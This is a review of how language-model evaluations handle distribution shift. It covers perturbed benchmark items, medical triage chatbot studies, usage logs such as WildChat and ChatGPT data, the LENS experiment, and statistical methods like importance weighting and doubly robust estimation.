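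This can't explain all of the decline. GPT-5.4 with reasoning fell from 86% to 63% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, where numbers rarely matter. But on GSM8K it fell from 96% to 73% with swapped letters, and the key probably caused part of that drop. Repeating the test with numbers left unchanged would show how much.

### Other languages and dialects

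An error that is realistic in one language may not be in another. To imitate typing errors in Chinese, Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with the ones next to them in the numbered list that computers use for characters. This lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on school maths problems from 94% to 64%. But most people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation and choosing a character, so their slips tend to produce characters that sound the same. When the researchers replaced English words with others that sound alike, the model's accuracy hardly changed. The 30-point drop may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary Chinese typing errors matter.

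A test in another language also has to separate the effect of the language from that of the alteration. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) is a benchmark of altered maths problems in Bangla. If a model does badly on one of them, the cause might be Bangla, the alteration or the combination of the two. Comparing the original and altered problems in both English and Bangla would show which. If the alteration lowers the score by 5 points in English and 15 in Bangla, then 10 of the 15 points lost in Bangla come from the combination.

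The same design works for dialects. A Scottish patient might write that she has a lump in her oxter, meaning her armpit. Speakers of the dialect should write such messages, because a language model may produce a caricature of it. Other speakers should check that the standard version means the same thing.

### Patients' messages and misleading cues

Patients also leave things out, play symptoms down or repeat a relative's guess. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, included some of these behaviours in 50 written urology cases. In August 2026 they sent each case, in Chinese, three times to each of six chatbots. Two experienced urologists decided how urgent each case was and classified the 900 replies, and a third expert settled disagreements.

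Overall, 89% of replies recommended the right level of care. Qwen 3.8-MAX did best and Claude Opus 4.8 worst, and their results can be calculated from their error counts. The percentages published for each level of urgency imply 25, 14 and 11 cases.

| Right level of care | Cases | Range across six models | Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department now | 25 | 93–100% | 100% | 93% |
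| Routine appointment | 14 | 79–88% | 88% | 81% |
| Stay at home and watch | 11 | 52–88% | 88% | 52% |

The models recognised nearly all emergencies, and most of the variation was in the least urgent cases. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, probably a far higher share than in normal chatbot use. If 5% of cases were emergencies, 35% were routine and 60% could be managed at home, Qwen's score would fall from 94% to about 89% and Claude's from 81% to about 64%. These estimates depend heavily on only 11 home cases, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant in the original set. Claude's errors on the home cases were also the safer kind, because it sent people to routine appointments they didn't need.

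Some replies recommended the right level of care but still gave unsafe advice. Two chatbots correctly told a man with a trapped, swollen foreskin to go to hospital, but also gave him detailed instructions for trying to fix it himself, which both urologists judged unsafe. About 3% of all replies contained a dangerous error.

The study by Cai and colleagues can't show how much the misleading cues mattered, because it doesn't report a separate score for the cases that contained them or include versions of those cases without the cues. In the case that worried the urologists most, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had a swollen, numb perineum and a slight fever. Claude partly attributed the numbness to his diabetes and recommended a routine visit "today or tomorrow", although the symptoms suggested a fast-moving infection that needs surgery. A version without the diabetes would have shown whether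 that detail misled the model, but diabetes also makes the infection more likely.

Cai and colleagues describe another study that did measure the effect of a misleading cue. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) ran 960 structured tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. When friends or relatives in the description played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice on borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. It also recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do better when an emergency has obvious hallmark features, which may be why the six chatbots recognised so many of the emergencies they were given.

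### Finding the cause of a drop

These studies give several reasons why a model might do worse on an altered item, each of which calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Reliance on a familiar pattern | People do equally well on both versions, and the model often gives the original answer |
| A harder item | People do worse on the altered version too |
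| An ambiguous question | Capable people give different answers and can defend them |
| An error in the answer key | Capable people agree with each other but not with the key |
| Luck | The drop disappears when the model tries again |

Most of these checks need people to attempt the altered items. If a model's accuracy falls from $M_0$ to $M_1$ and people's from $H_0$ to $H_1$, the part of the drop specific to the model is

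$$(M_0-M_1)-(H_0-H_1).$$

Comparing drops in accuracy can lead to a different conclusion from comparing increases in errors if the model and people start at different scores. Suppose the model falls from 95% on the original items to 79% on the altered ones, while people fall from 70% to 58%. The drops of 16 and 12 points suggest that most of the model's drop comes from harder items. But the model makes about four times as many errors and people only 1.4 times as many, which suggests that most of its drop has another cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people who do about as well as the model on the original items. If all four scores are near 80% and each is based on 400 answers, the standard error of the difference between the two drops is about 4 points.

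Each person should also see only one version of a problem, because solving the original teaches them the method. A model can see every version if each starts in a new conversation. People and models need the same instructions, and researchers have to decide whether people may use pen and paper and whether the model may run code. *MATH-Perturb* used PhD students to write and check its problems but reports scores only for models, so its results don't show how much harder the new-method problems are for people. Golikov and colleagues consider their rewrites trivial for a person with pen and paper. They used a program to confirm that each rewrite was reversible, which shows that it keeps the information in the original problem but doesn't measure how often a person would make a mistake while copying out a whole problem letter by letter.

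Researchers can also match difficulty directly by writing new problems that people find as hard as the altered ones but that don't resemble any well-known problem. If the model does worse on the altered problems, their resemblance to a familiar problem is probably misleading it. Zhu and colleagues used a related control for typing errors, which they put either in the part of a maths problem that mattered or in an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the errors were in the part that mattered and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence, so the mere presence of misspelt words was not the main cause of the larger drop.

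In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and had it choose from ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. It chose acceptable actions in every mild and intermediate case and insufficiently urgent ones in nearly every emergency. For a sudden, severe headache, it usually chose self-care. But the instructions were ambiguous. They told the model to behave as a layperson and avoid medical advice, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do instead of saying what they should do. Harada judged the answers by a fixed set of rules, with no clinician involved. The study also varied the imaginary patients' age, anxiety and health literacy, but the failure rate in emergencies was almost 100% in every group, so it couldn't have detected an effect of any of these on the emergency results.

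Repeating each item helps distinguish a lasting weakness from bad luck. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that it answers correctly once and then fails on an identical copy is $p(1-p)$, or 25% when $p$ is one half. Huang and colleagues ran the edited seating problem 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it in half of the runs, so a single run would have either hidden the weakness or made it look total.

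Testing a model repeatedly with the same wording doesn't show whether other wordings would give the same result. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) therefore generated five rewordings of each question and calculated a margin of error across them. GPT-4.1 was noticeably sensitive to phrasing on hard questions. A smaller model wrote the rewordings, so a person would need to check that they kept the original meaning.

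Consistent answers can still be wrong. When Harada reduced the randomness in GPT-4o mini's output, the agreement among its repeated answers on the emergencies rose from about 0.45 to over 0.9, but every action it recommended was still too weak.

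## Records of real use and how prompts change

Altered questions can show that a model mishandles typing errors or changed rules, but not how often either occurs in real use. Researchers need records of real conversations to measure that. These records are the most direct evidence about a target distribution, but they offer much less evidence about whether the answers were good.

### What people ask for

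The largest study of ordinary chatbot use, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Language models sorted the messages so that no researcher read any. Nearly 80% of the messages sought practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), information, or help with writing. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on the user's own text. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

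Common evaluations test a different mix of capabilities from the one seen in real use. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted the 100 most common tasks in a collection of four million Claude prompts into six overlapping capabilities. They then checked whether each capability was tested by any of about 20 benchmarks that developers cited when releasing models.

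| Capability | Share of use, top 100 tasks | Covered by developers' benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generating new text or ideas | 25.5% | No |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | No |

The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than it looks. Miller and Tang count correcting faulty software as both reviewing work and technical assistance, and some coding benchmarks test it. But Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for improving the tone of someone's email, which is close to what many ChatGPT users want. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions individually and found that about 65% of the English ones fell outside their benchmark's advertised subject.

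The mix of uses also differs between chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with an earlier figure of 33% for Claude, but the Claude figure covers only work-related conversations. Work made up 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, so even if every programming message was for work, programming would be at most about 16% of work messages, or half of Claude's share. A benchmark weighted to match how people use Claude would therefore contain far too much code to represent how people use ChatGPT.

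Within companies, the ranking of uses also depends on whether one counts users or messages. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, six months after each had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many users asked legal and financial questions, but these made up relatively few messages. A firm that weights its evaluation by messages will therefore give legal questions little weight, even if wrong answers to them would do the most harm.

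The mix of uses also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its *Economic Index* that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An evaluation built from a week of logs in May would contain very few of these conversations, so its score would be a poor measure of how well the model performs when demand for tax help is highest.

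### What the logs leave out

The consumer study of ChatGPT excludes users who gave their age as under 18, opted out of having their messages used for training, or weren't logged in. It also excludes deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business and education plans. Tutoring and teaching make up about 10% of the messages studied, but the true share is probably higher because under-18s are excluded. The company study excludes personal accounts and programs that call the model directly, so an employee who pastes a contract into her own free account counts as a consumer.

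Logs also contain only the questions people chose to ask, and that choice depends on what they think the model can do. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot can't read spreadsheets won't upload one. An evaluator who takes test tasks only from logs will miss tasks that people would bring if they understood the model better.

Anthropic writes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because much of the work now happens in long sessions with agents. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A test with one prompt and one answer is much closer to the Claude Code session than to the chat conversation.

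The most serious omission from transcripts is the outcome, such as whether the email got a reply or the patient went to hospital, so researchers usually ask a language model whether the conversation succeeded. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) measures success by asking Claude questions about the transcripts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had GPT-4o-mini label whether each conversation completed the user's task, then labelled 300 conversations themselves. They agreed with each other on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Many disagreements concerned conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user just said "Hi". If two careful readers disagree this often, a model's success rating can't be a precise measure of s(x), the chance of success on a given input.

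### New users and old habits

Prompts can change because existing users change their habits or because new users behave differently. Hicke and Tomlinson separated these two causes by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed, however. Most of the trend came from people who joined later and behaved differently from the start.

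In their consumer study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern. The share of work messages fell mainly because of changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. Both findings can be right, because a group's mix of messages can change without anyone in it adopting a new use. Suppose one person sends ten work messages a day and another sends ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending thirty personal messages a day, personal messages rise from 50% to 75% of the total.

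In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who have used Claude for longer get more successful responses, and credited the habits and strategies they had developed. But people who get poor results may stop using it. On Bing Copilot, heavy users differed from light ones in their very first conversations, and task completion rose by no more than 2% over a user's history. Copilot in 2024 was a different product, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, but it makes a comparison between long-term and new users weak evidence for it.

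The Copilot result suggests that evaluators should track who is joining. If a hospital opens its letter-writing tool to a new department, the prompts may change suddenly even though all existing users use the tool as they did before.

### WildChat

Outside researchers can't inspect the companies' logs, so many use WildChat, the public collection in which O'Brien and colleagues looked for programmers' misconceptions. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. The first full release holds about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. About 22% of users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

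WildChat's users are unusual. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people shared the link on Reddit. It required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted anonymity. Automatic filters flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger version of WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%.

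Many of the records are templated prompts rather than real conversations. In 39% of the larger version, the opening text matches that of at least a hundred others, as happens when a program repeatedly sends the same instructions with one detail changed. The most common templates mostly arrived in bursts after September 2024. The exception is a long set of instructions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which appears about 146,000 times. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing such logs, also shows a cluster of Midjourney prompts in the earlier version.

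### The LENS experiment

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to test what happens when a model trained on one set of users' prompts meets another set. They call their method LENS. They kept 479,000 conversations labelled as English, took only the first prompt and reply from each, and divided them in three ways:

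- **Time.** Twelve equal blocks in date order, which they call months.
- **User group.** Eight groups, defined by how early a user first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent.
- **Place.** Nine cities, states and regions, including California, Michigan, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

They then fine-tuned three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on prompts and replies from one part of the data. To test a model trained on Tokyo's prompts, for example, they gave it 100 prompts from California. A second copy of the same base model, trained on other prompts from California, answered the same 100. This copy is the "oracle" because it was trained on data from the target distribution. GPT-4o then picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie.

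There were 192 such settings: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places. Training three base models on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each set once for every setting that uses it. The 27 sets contain about 225,000 prompts in total, with some overlap.

### Four measures of shift

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how far the prompts in each setting had shifted. They compared 1,000 training prompts (from distribution $P$) with 1,000 target prompts (from $Q$), using four measures that detect different kinds of shift.

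**MAUVE** detects changes in how common each kind of prompt is. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced it in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A program divides these into clusters, which reduces $P$ and $Q$ to two sets of proportions. It then compares each with a series of blends,

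$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,$$

using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/R_i)$, which is zero when two sets of proportions match. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the divergences from $P$ and from $Q$ trace a curve, and the area under a rescaled version of it is the MAUVE score. A score of 1 means the proportions are the same, and a score near 0 means the two collections have almost no clusters in common.

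**The Δ-score** detects whether the new prompts are untypical of the old ones. It gives each prompt a depth, $D$, which is higher the closer the prompt lies to the centre of the training collection. The score is the chance that a random target prompt $Y$ is at least as central as a random training prompt $X$:

$$\Delta(P,Q)=\Pr[D(X,P)\le D(Y,P)].$$

This value is 0.5 if the prompts have not changed. It falls when the new prompts lie at the edges of the old collection. It can miss a shift that MAUVE would detect, for example if some new prompts moved towards the centre and others away from it.

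**Perplexity** detects text that surprises the fine-tuned model. If the model gives each successive word fragment $y_i$ a probability $p(y_i|y_{<i})$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i|y_{<i})\right),$$

so it rises as the fragments become harder to predict.

BLEU detects changes in wording by counting how many sequences of one to four words the two collections share, with a penalty for differences in length. The score drops when the topic changes, but also when the same request is worded differently.

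### What LENS found

| | Time | User group | Place | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower = more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower = more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity (higher = more shift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| BLEU (lower = more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Lost to the oracle | 44% | 87% | 88% | not reported |
| Beat the oracle | 37% | 2% | 1% | not reported |
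| Tied | 16% | 9% | 9% | not reported |

(By the formula, perplexity can't be less than 1, so the published figures must be on some other scale. The comparison between columns may still mean something.)

The shift was largest between places on all four measures. Across time, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and test lengthened. Overall, Seegmiller and Preum report an average performance loss of 73% and conclude that the ability to follow instructions doesn't transfer when the prompts shift.

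The 73% is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in quality. If the oracle's answers all deserved 4.1 out of 5 and the other model's all deserved 4.0, a perfect judge would report a loss rate of 100% for a difference that few users would notice. The loss rate also has to be compared with the win rate, because two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%. Across time, the mismatched model lost 44% and won 37%, so the oracle won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. Part of this small advantage may have come from better teachers, because the replies in WildChat came increasingly from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.

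### Why user groups lose more than months

User groups show slightly less shift than months on MAUVE, yet the mismatched model loses almost every comparison with the oracle. One reason is that the oracle's training data is chosen differently in the two designs. For a test on month 5, the oracle trained on prompts from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth were from the target month. If the mismatched model had trained on months 0 to 2, half of the oracle's prompts came from the same pool as that model's. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the target and none of the mismatched model's did. Loss rates from the two designs therefore aren't comparable. For example, Tokyo and California have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the loss rate was 77%.

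This does not explain why the losses were so large. Excluding ties, the oracle won about 98% of comparisons for user groups and 99% for places. Results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on WildChat and tested it against Vicuna, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on a different collection of chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, the WildChat model won 31% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. The test questions and training methods were different, but it is odd that replacing the whole collection mattered so much less than replacing Michigan data with Pennsylvania data.

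Every pair of groups appears twice, with each group supplying the oracle once. If one group simply had better replies, the mismatched model would lose one comparison and win the other. It hardly ever won either, so something other than better data must favour whichever model is the oracle.

Repeated templates could cause this. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts and kept the oracle's training and test prompts separate, but two copies of a template with different details count as different prompts. In a sample of prompts they drew to label by hand, one template from the high-volume users, which asks for a very short reply to a message, came up several times. The training data for an oracle trained on that group may include hundreds of near-copies of a test question along with GPT's answers, while its rival's training data includes none.

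Templates probably aren't the whole explanation. Low-volume users wrote more varied prompts, so their oracle should have had a smaller advantage. But the loss rates for user groups had a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so models tested on low-volume users must have lost nearly as often as the rest. Loss rates for random splits of the data, which are missing from the last column of the table, would help explain this. Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift between these splits but don't report the loss rates. If two models trained on separate random samples split their comparisons evenly, the 87% reflects a real difference between groups, but if the one labelled "oracle" still won nearly every time, the procedure would be at fault.

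### Places, languages and the judge

The example from Paris is in French and asks for a clear explanation of a "pipeline" for the user's documentation. The data were supposed to be in English, so the language filter let some French through. A model trained on the Massachusetts data might well lose to one trained on the Paris data when the question is in French, which would be much less surprising than the paper's conclusion.

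However, language can't explain most of the shift between places. Five of the nine places are American states, which make up 20 of the 72 settings. The overall MAUVE average is 0.05, so these 20 could average no more than about 0.19 even if all the others were zero. People in Michigan and New York surely don't differ that much in what they want from a chatbot. A few prolific users in each state are a likelier cause. Both of the Massachusetts prompts printed in the paper ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two of the Pennsylvania ones ask for scripts about college sport. The experiment may therefore be measuring differences between individuals more than between places.

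The evidence about change over time has a similar weakness. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that prompts became longer and more structured as users grew familiar with the model, and one of their examples is the Midjourney template. Many people pasting the same instructions isn't good evidence that users in general learned to write better prompts. Seegmiller and Preum also sampled in a way that brings out the contrast, pairing prompts from the most typical tenth of the training data with prompts from the least typical tenth of the target data. They present this part of the work as exploratory.

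No person judged the answers. GPT-4o may favour answers that resemble those of OpenAI's models, and the oracle had learned from OpenAI's replies to similar prompts. GPT-4o was told to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have done so. If people graded a few hundred of the pairs, with the answers in shuffled order and an absolute score for each, their grades would show whether they agree with GPT-4o and how large the difference in quality is.

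### How far the result reaches

The setup in LENS most closely resembles the situation of a company that fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand prompts from its first customers, then sells it to a different kind of customer. The result gives such a company a reason to test the model on the new customers' prompts, even if it doubts the 87% figure.

A large general model differs from the model trained only on Tokyo prompts because its developers train it on far more material, probably including prompts from many countries and kinds of user. LENS includes no such model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen did no better than the 7-billion one, but both are small and had the same narrow fine-tuning. The prompts also date from 2023 and 2024 and include only the first message of each conversation, although about 41% of WildChat conversations continue beyond it.

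Researchers could check whether a current general model has the same weakness without training anything. They could give one fixed model a sample of prompts from each user group, place and month, and have people who know the subject grade the answers. If success on similar tasks differed between groups, that would be a concept shift. If overall success differed only because some groups bring harder tasks, the shift would be in the mix of tasks, and the evaluator could correct for it by weighting the results to match the target group's mix.

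## Statistical methods for diagnosing a shift and estimating its effect

Suppose the hospital's letter-writing model does worse this year than it did in last year's evaluation. The cause may be a covariate shift (more of the cases it always found hard) or a concept shift (less success on the same kinds of case). An evaluator can tell these apart by working in this order:

1. Define the target distribution, including whose inputs count, over what period, and what success means.
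2. Test whether the new inputs differ from the evaluated ones by more than chance.
3. Compare success within each stratum, which is a subgroup of inputs or users.
4. Split the overall drop into a part due to the mix of strata and a part due to changes within them.
5. Collect more human labels (people's verdicts on individual outputs) where the remaining uncertainty is largest.

Defining the target takes no statistics, but a badly chosen sample makes every later step unreliable. The hospital needs a random sample of this year's letters, not just the letters that drew complaints. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate the problem using PRISM, a collection of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. When they made responses the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others,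 the estimates of average satisfaction stayed biased however many ratings they drew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time.

### Testing whether the inputs differ

Any two samples of prompts differ somewhat, and a two-sample test checks whether the difference is too large to put down to chance. (MAUVE and perplexity, which Seegmiller and Preum used on WildChat, give the size of a shift but don't by themselves rule out chance.) With text, evaluators can train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, then try it on prompts it has not seen, half of them old and half new. If nothing has changed, it will be right about 50% of the time. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the method to road scenarios, measures the shift by how far the accuracy $\hat a$ exceeds one half:

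$$\hat\gamma=\max\left(0,\ \hat a-\tfrac12\right).$$

With 200 test prompts, guessing gives an accuracy between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so only an accuracy above 57% is good evidence of a shift.

In the earlier example, 90% of the evaluation's cases are common and 10% are rare, while 40% of the users' cases are common and 60% are rare. A classifier that can only tell common from rare does best by labeling every common case old and every rare case new. It is right about 90% of the old cases and 60% of the new ones, or 75% overall, so $\hat\gamma$ is 0.25.

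A classifier can be highly accurate even when the shift doesn't matter. If the hospital's software starts printing dates in a new format, the classifier can separate the two years perfectly although the letters are no harder to write. Someone should therefore read the prompts that it classifies most confidently. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a problem, because the classifier uses only the inputs and would miss a fall in success on identical ones. The road-scenario method also searches for the kinds of input that changed, but only when the overall shift is moderate, since a local search adds little when almost everything is different.

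### Comparing results by stratum

If a stratum makes up 5% of use and its success rate falls by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only one point. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. At the same sampling rates, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, while one that pooled all the topics never did, even when a strong judge model scored 30% of the outputs.

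The difficulty with separate results is that each one comes from few labels. Kawano and colleagues spread 932 labels over 34 types of benchmark question, about 27 for each, and the typical error in a success rate was 8.2 points. They reduced this by smoothing, which pulls a noisy result $z$ towards the value $m$ that the other strata would suggest:

$$k z+(1-k)m,\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+d}.$$

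Here $d$ is the sampling variance of $z$, and $\tau^2$ is how much the true values for the strata vary around $m$. The best version cut the typical error to 5.9 points. Most of that reduction came from extra information, such as the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and little came from pooling alone.

Smoothing can hide the stratum an evaluator is looking for. Suppose doctors accept six of ten letters from a new department, the rate predicted from other departments is 90%, and departments usually differ by about 10 points. Then $k$, the weight on the new department's own data, is 0.29, and the smoothed estimate is 81%. That estimate is sensible for an ordinary department but poor if this department's patients are unlike those in the others.

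### Weighting the old results

An evaluator who knows the new mix can reuse old labels by giving each item an importance weight, which is its type's share of cases in use divided by its share in the evaluation. Common cases get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and rare ones get 0.6/0.1, or 6. With the earlier success rates of 95% and 60%, the weighted average is again 74%.

The cost is precision, because a few items now dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

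$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 items with 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, this comes to

$$\frac{1000^2}{900\times0.44^2+100\times6^2}\approx265.$$

Even the effective sample size slightly overstates the precision here, because success on rare cases is also more variable. The weighted 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with under 2 for the original 91.5%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) treats an effective size below half the actual one as a warning sign. Only 5 of the 120 weighted comparisons it reports fell below half, though the lowest was just 14%.

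Nobody can count how often each possible prompt occurs, so the weights for text usually have to come from a statistical model. The classifier from the two-sample test can supply them. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new prompts and gives a prompt a probability $c$ of being new, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. A rare case in the example has a probability of 0.6/0.7, which again gives a weight of 6. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead fits one model to the prompts of an existing coding benchmark and another to those of a new one, and uses both to predict a language model's score on the new benchmark.

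Weighting can't help with inputs that the evaluation left out altogether. If a tenth of this year's letters are in Polish and none of the 1,000 in the evaluation were, there are no Polish results to weight.

### Splitting a drop into its parts

Now suppose doctors grade a sample of this year's work and find that the model is still right on 95% of common cases but only 45% of rare ones. Its success rate in use is

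0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 45 = 65%.

The change of mix accounts for 17.5 points (from 91.5 to 74) of the total drop of 26.5, and the fall within the rare stratum accounts for the other 9 (from 74 to 65). Weighting could not have revealed those 9 points, because it only changes how much each of last year's verdicts counts.

The split isn't unique, because the same 15-point fall on rare cases matters more if there are more of them:

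| Mix used to value the fall on rare cases | Due to the mix | Due to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| This year's use (40% common, 60% rare) | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| The original evaluation (90%, 10%) | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| A mix shared by both (76%, 24%) | 23.0 | 3.5 |

The first row is the useful one for deciding what to repair, because restoring the success rate on rare cases to 60% would raise the overall success rate in use by 9 percentage points.

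The shared mix comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common an input is in the old and new data, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only for inputs that are common in both. With two strata this seems needlessly complicated. With real text, though, many inputs occur on only one side, and nobody can compare old and new success on an input that only one sample contains.

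Their method splits a drop in performance into three parts, each with its own remedy. They illustrate it with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia and was right 70% of the time there, but 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model often got wrong in West Virginia, the developers can retrain it on the old data with those people counted more heavily. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developers need new labels or a variable that explains the difference. If the errors come from kinds of people rarely found in West Virginia, the developers need to survey those people.

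Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky tested the method on census records and satellite images. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) has since applied it to language models that stand in for consumer panels. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) goes further by attributing each part to particular variables.

### Where to collect new labels

The first few labels from use are rarely enough to confirm a fall. If the 45% came from 40 rare cases, its confidence interval would run from about 30% to 60%, so there might have been no fall.

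More labels do the most good in strata that are both common in use and unpredictable. For a stratum with share $Q$ and success rate $s$, the best number is proportional to

$$Q\sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

That is 0.09 for common cases and 0.30 for rare ones, so about 77% of the new labels should go to rare cases. With 100 labels on rare cases and 30 on common ones, this year's estimate would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points. This is almost as precise as reweighting the 1,000 old labels, and the estimate would centre on 65% instead of 74%.

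Within each stratum, the evaluator should still choose items at random. Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, when evaluators estimate an average by combining an automatic judge's scores with human labels, selecting individual outputs the judge seems unsure about does no better in large samples than labelling at a fixed rate.

### Doubly robust estimates

When there are no labels from use yet, an evaluator can combine weighting with a prediction. Let $g(x)$ be a statistical model's prediction of how likely the language model is to succeed on input $x$. The doubly robust estimate averages these predictions over $m$ inputs from use, then corrects them with $n$ evaluated items:

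$$\hat S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,\bigl(y_j-g(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if the language model succeeded on evaluated item $j$ and 0 if it failed. The estimate comes out right if either the predictions or the weights are right:

| Predicted success on rare cases | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (wrong) | 0.44 and 6 (right) | 86% | −12 | 74% |
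| 60% (right) | 1 and 1 (wrong) | 74% | 0 | 74% |
| 80% (wrong) | 1 and 1 (wrong) | 86% | −2 | 84% |

No row gives 65%, because every label comes from last year. The method protects against a bad predictor or bad weights, but not against a change in the success rate on inputs that look the same.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied this to human ratings. Their raters differed from the intended users, and some dropped out before rating everything. As an extra input to the predictor, they used scores from language models told to imitate people of a given age, background and so on. The results below are the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average rating:

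| Method | PRISM | DICES (ratings of harmful content) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Combined with model scores, no correction for the shift (PPI++) | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |

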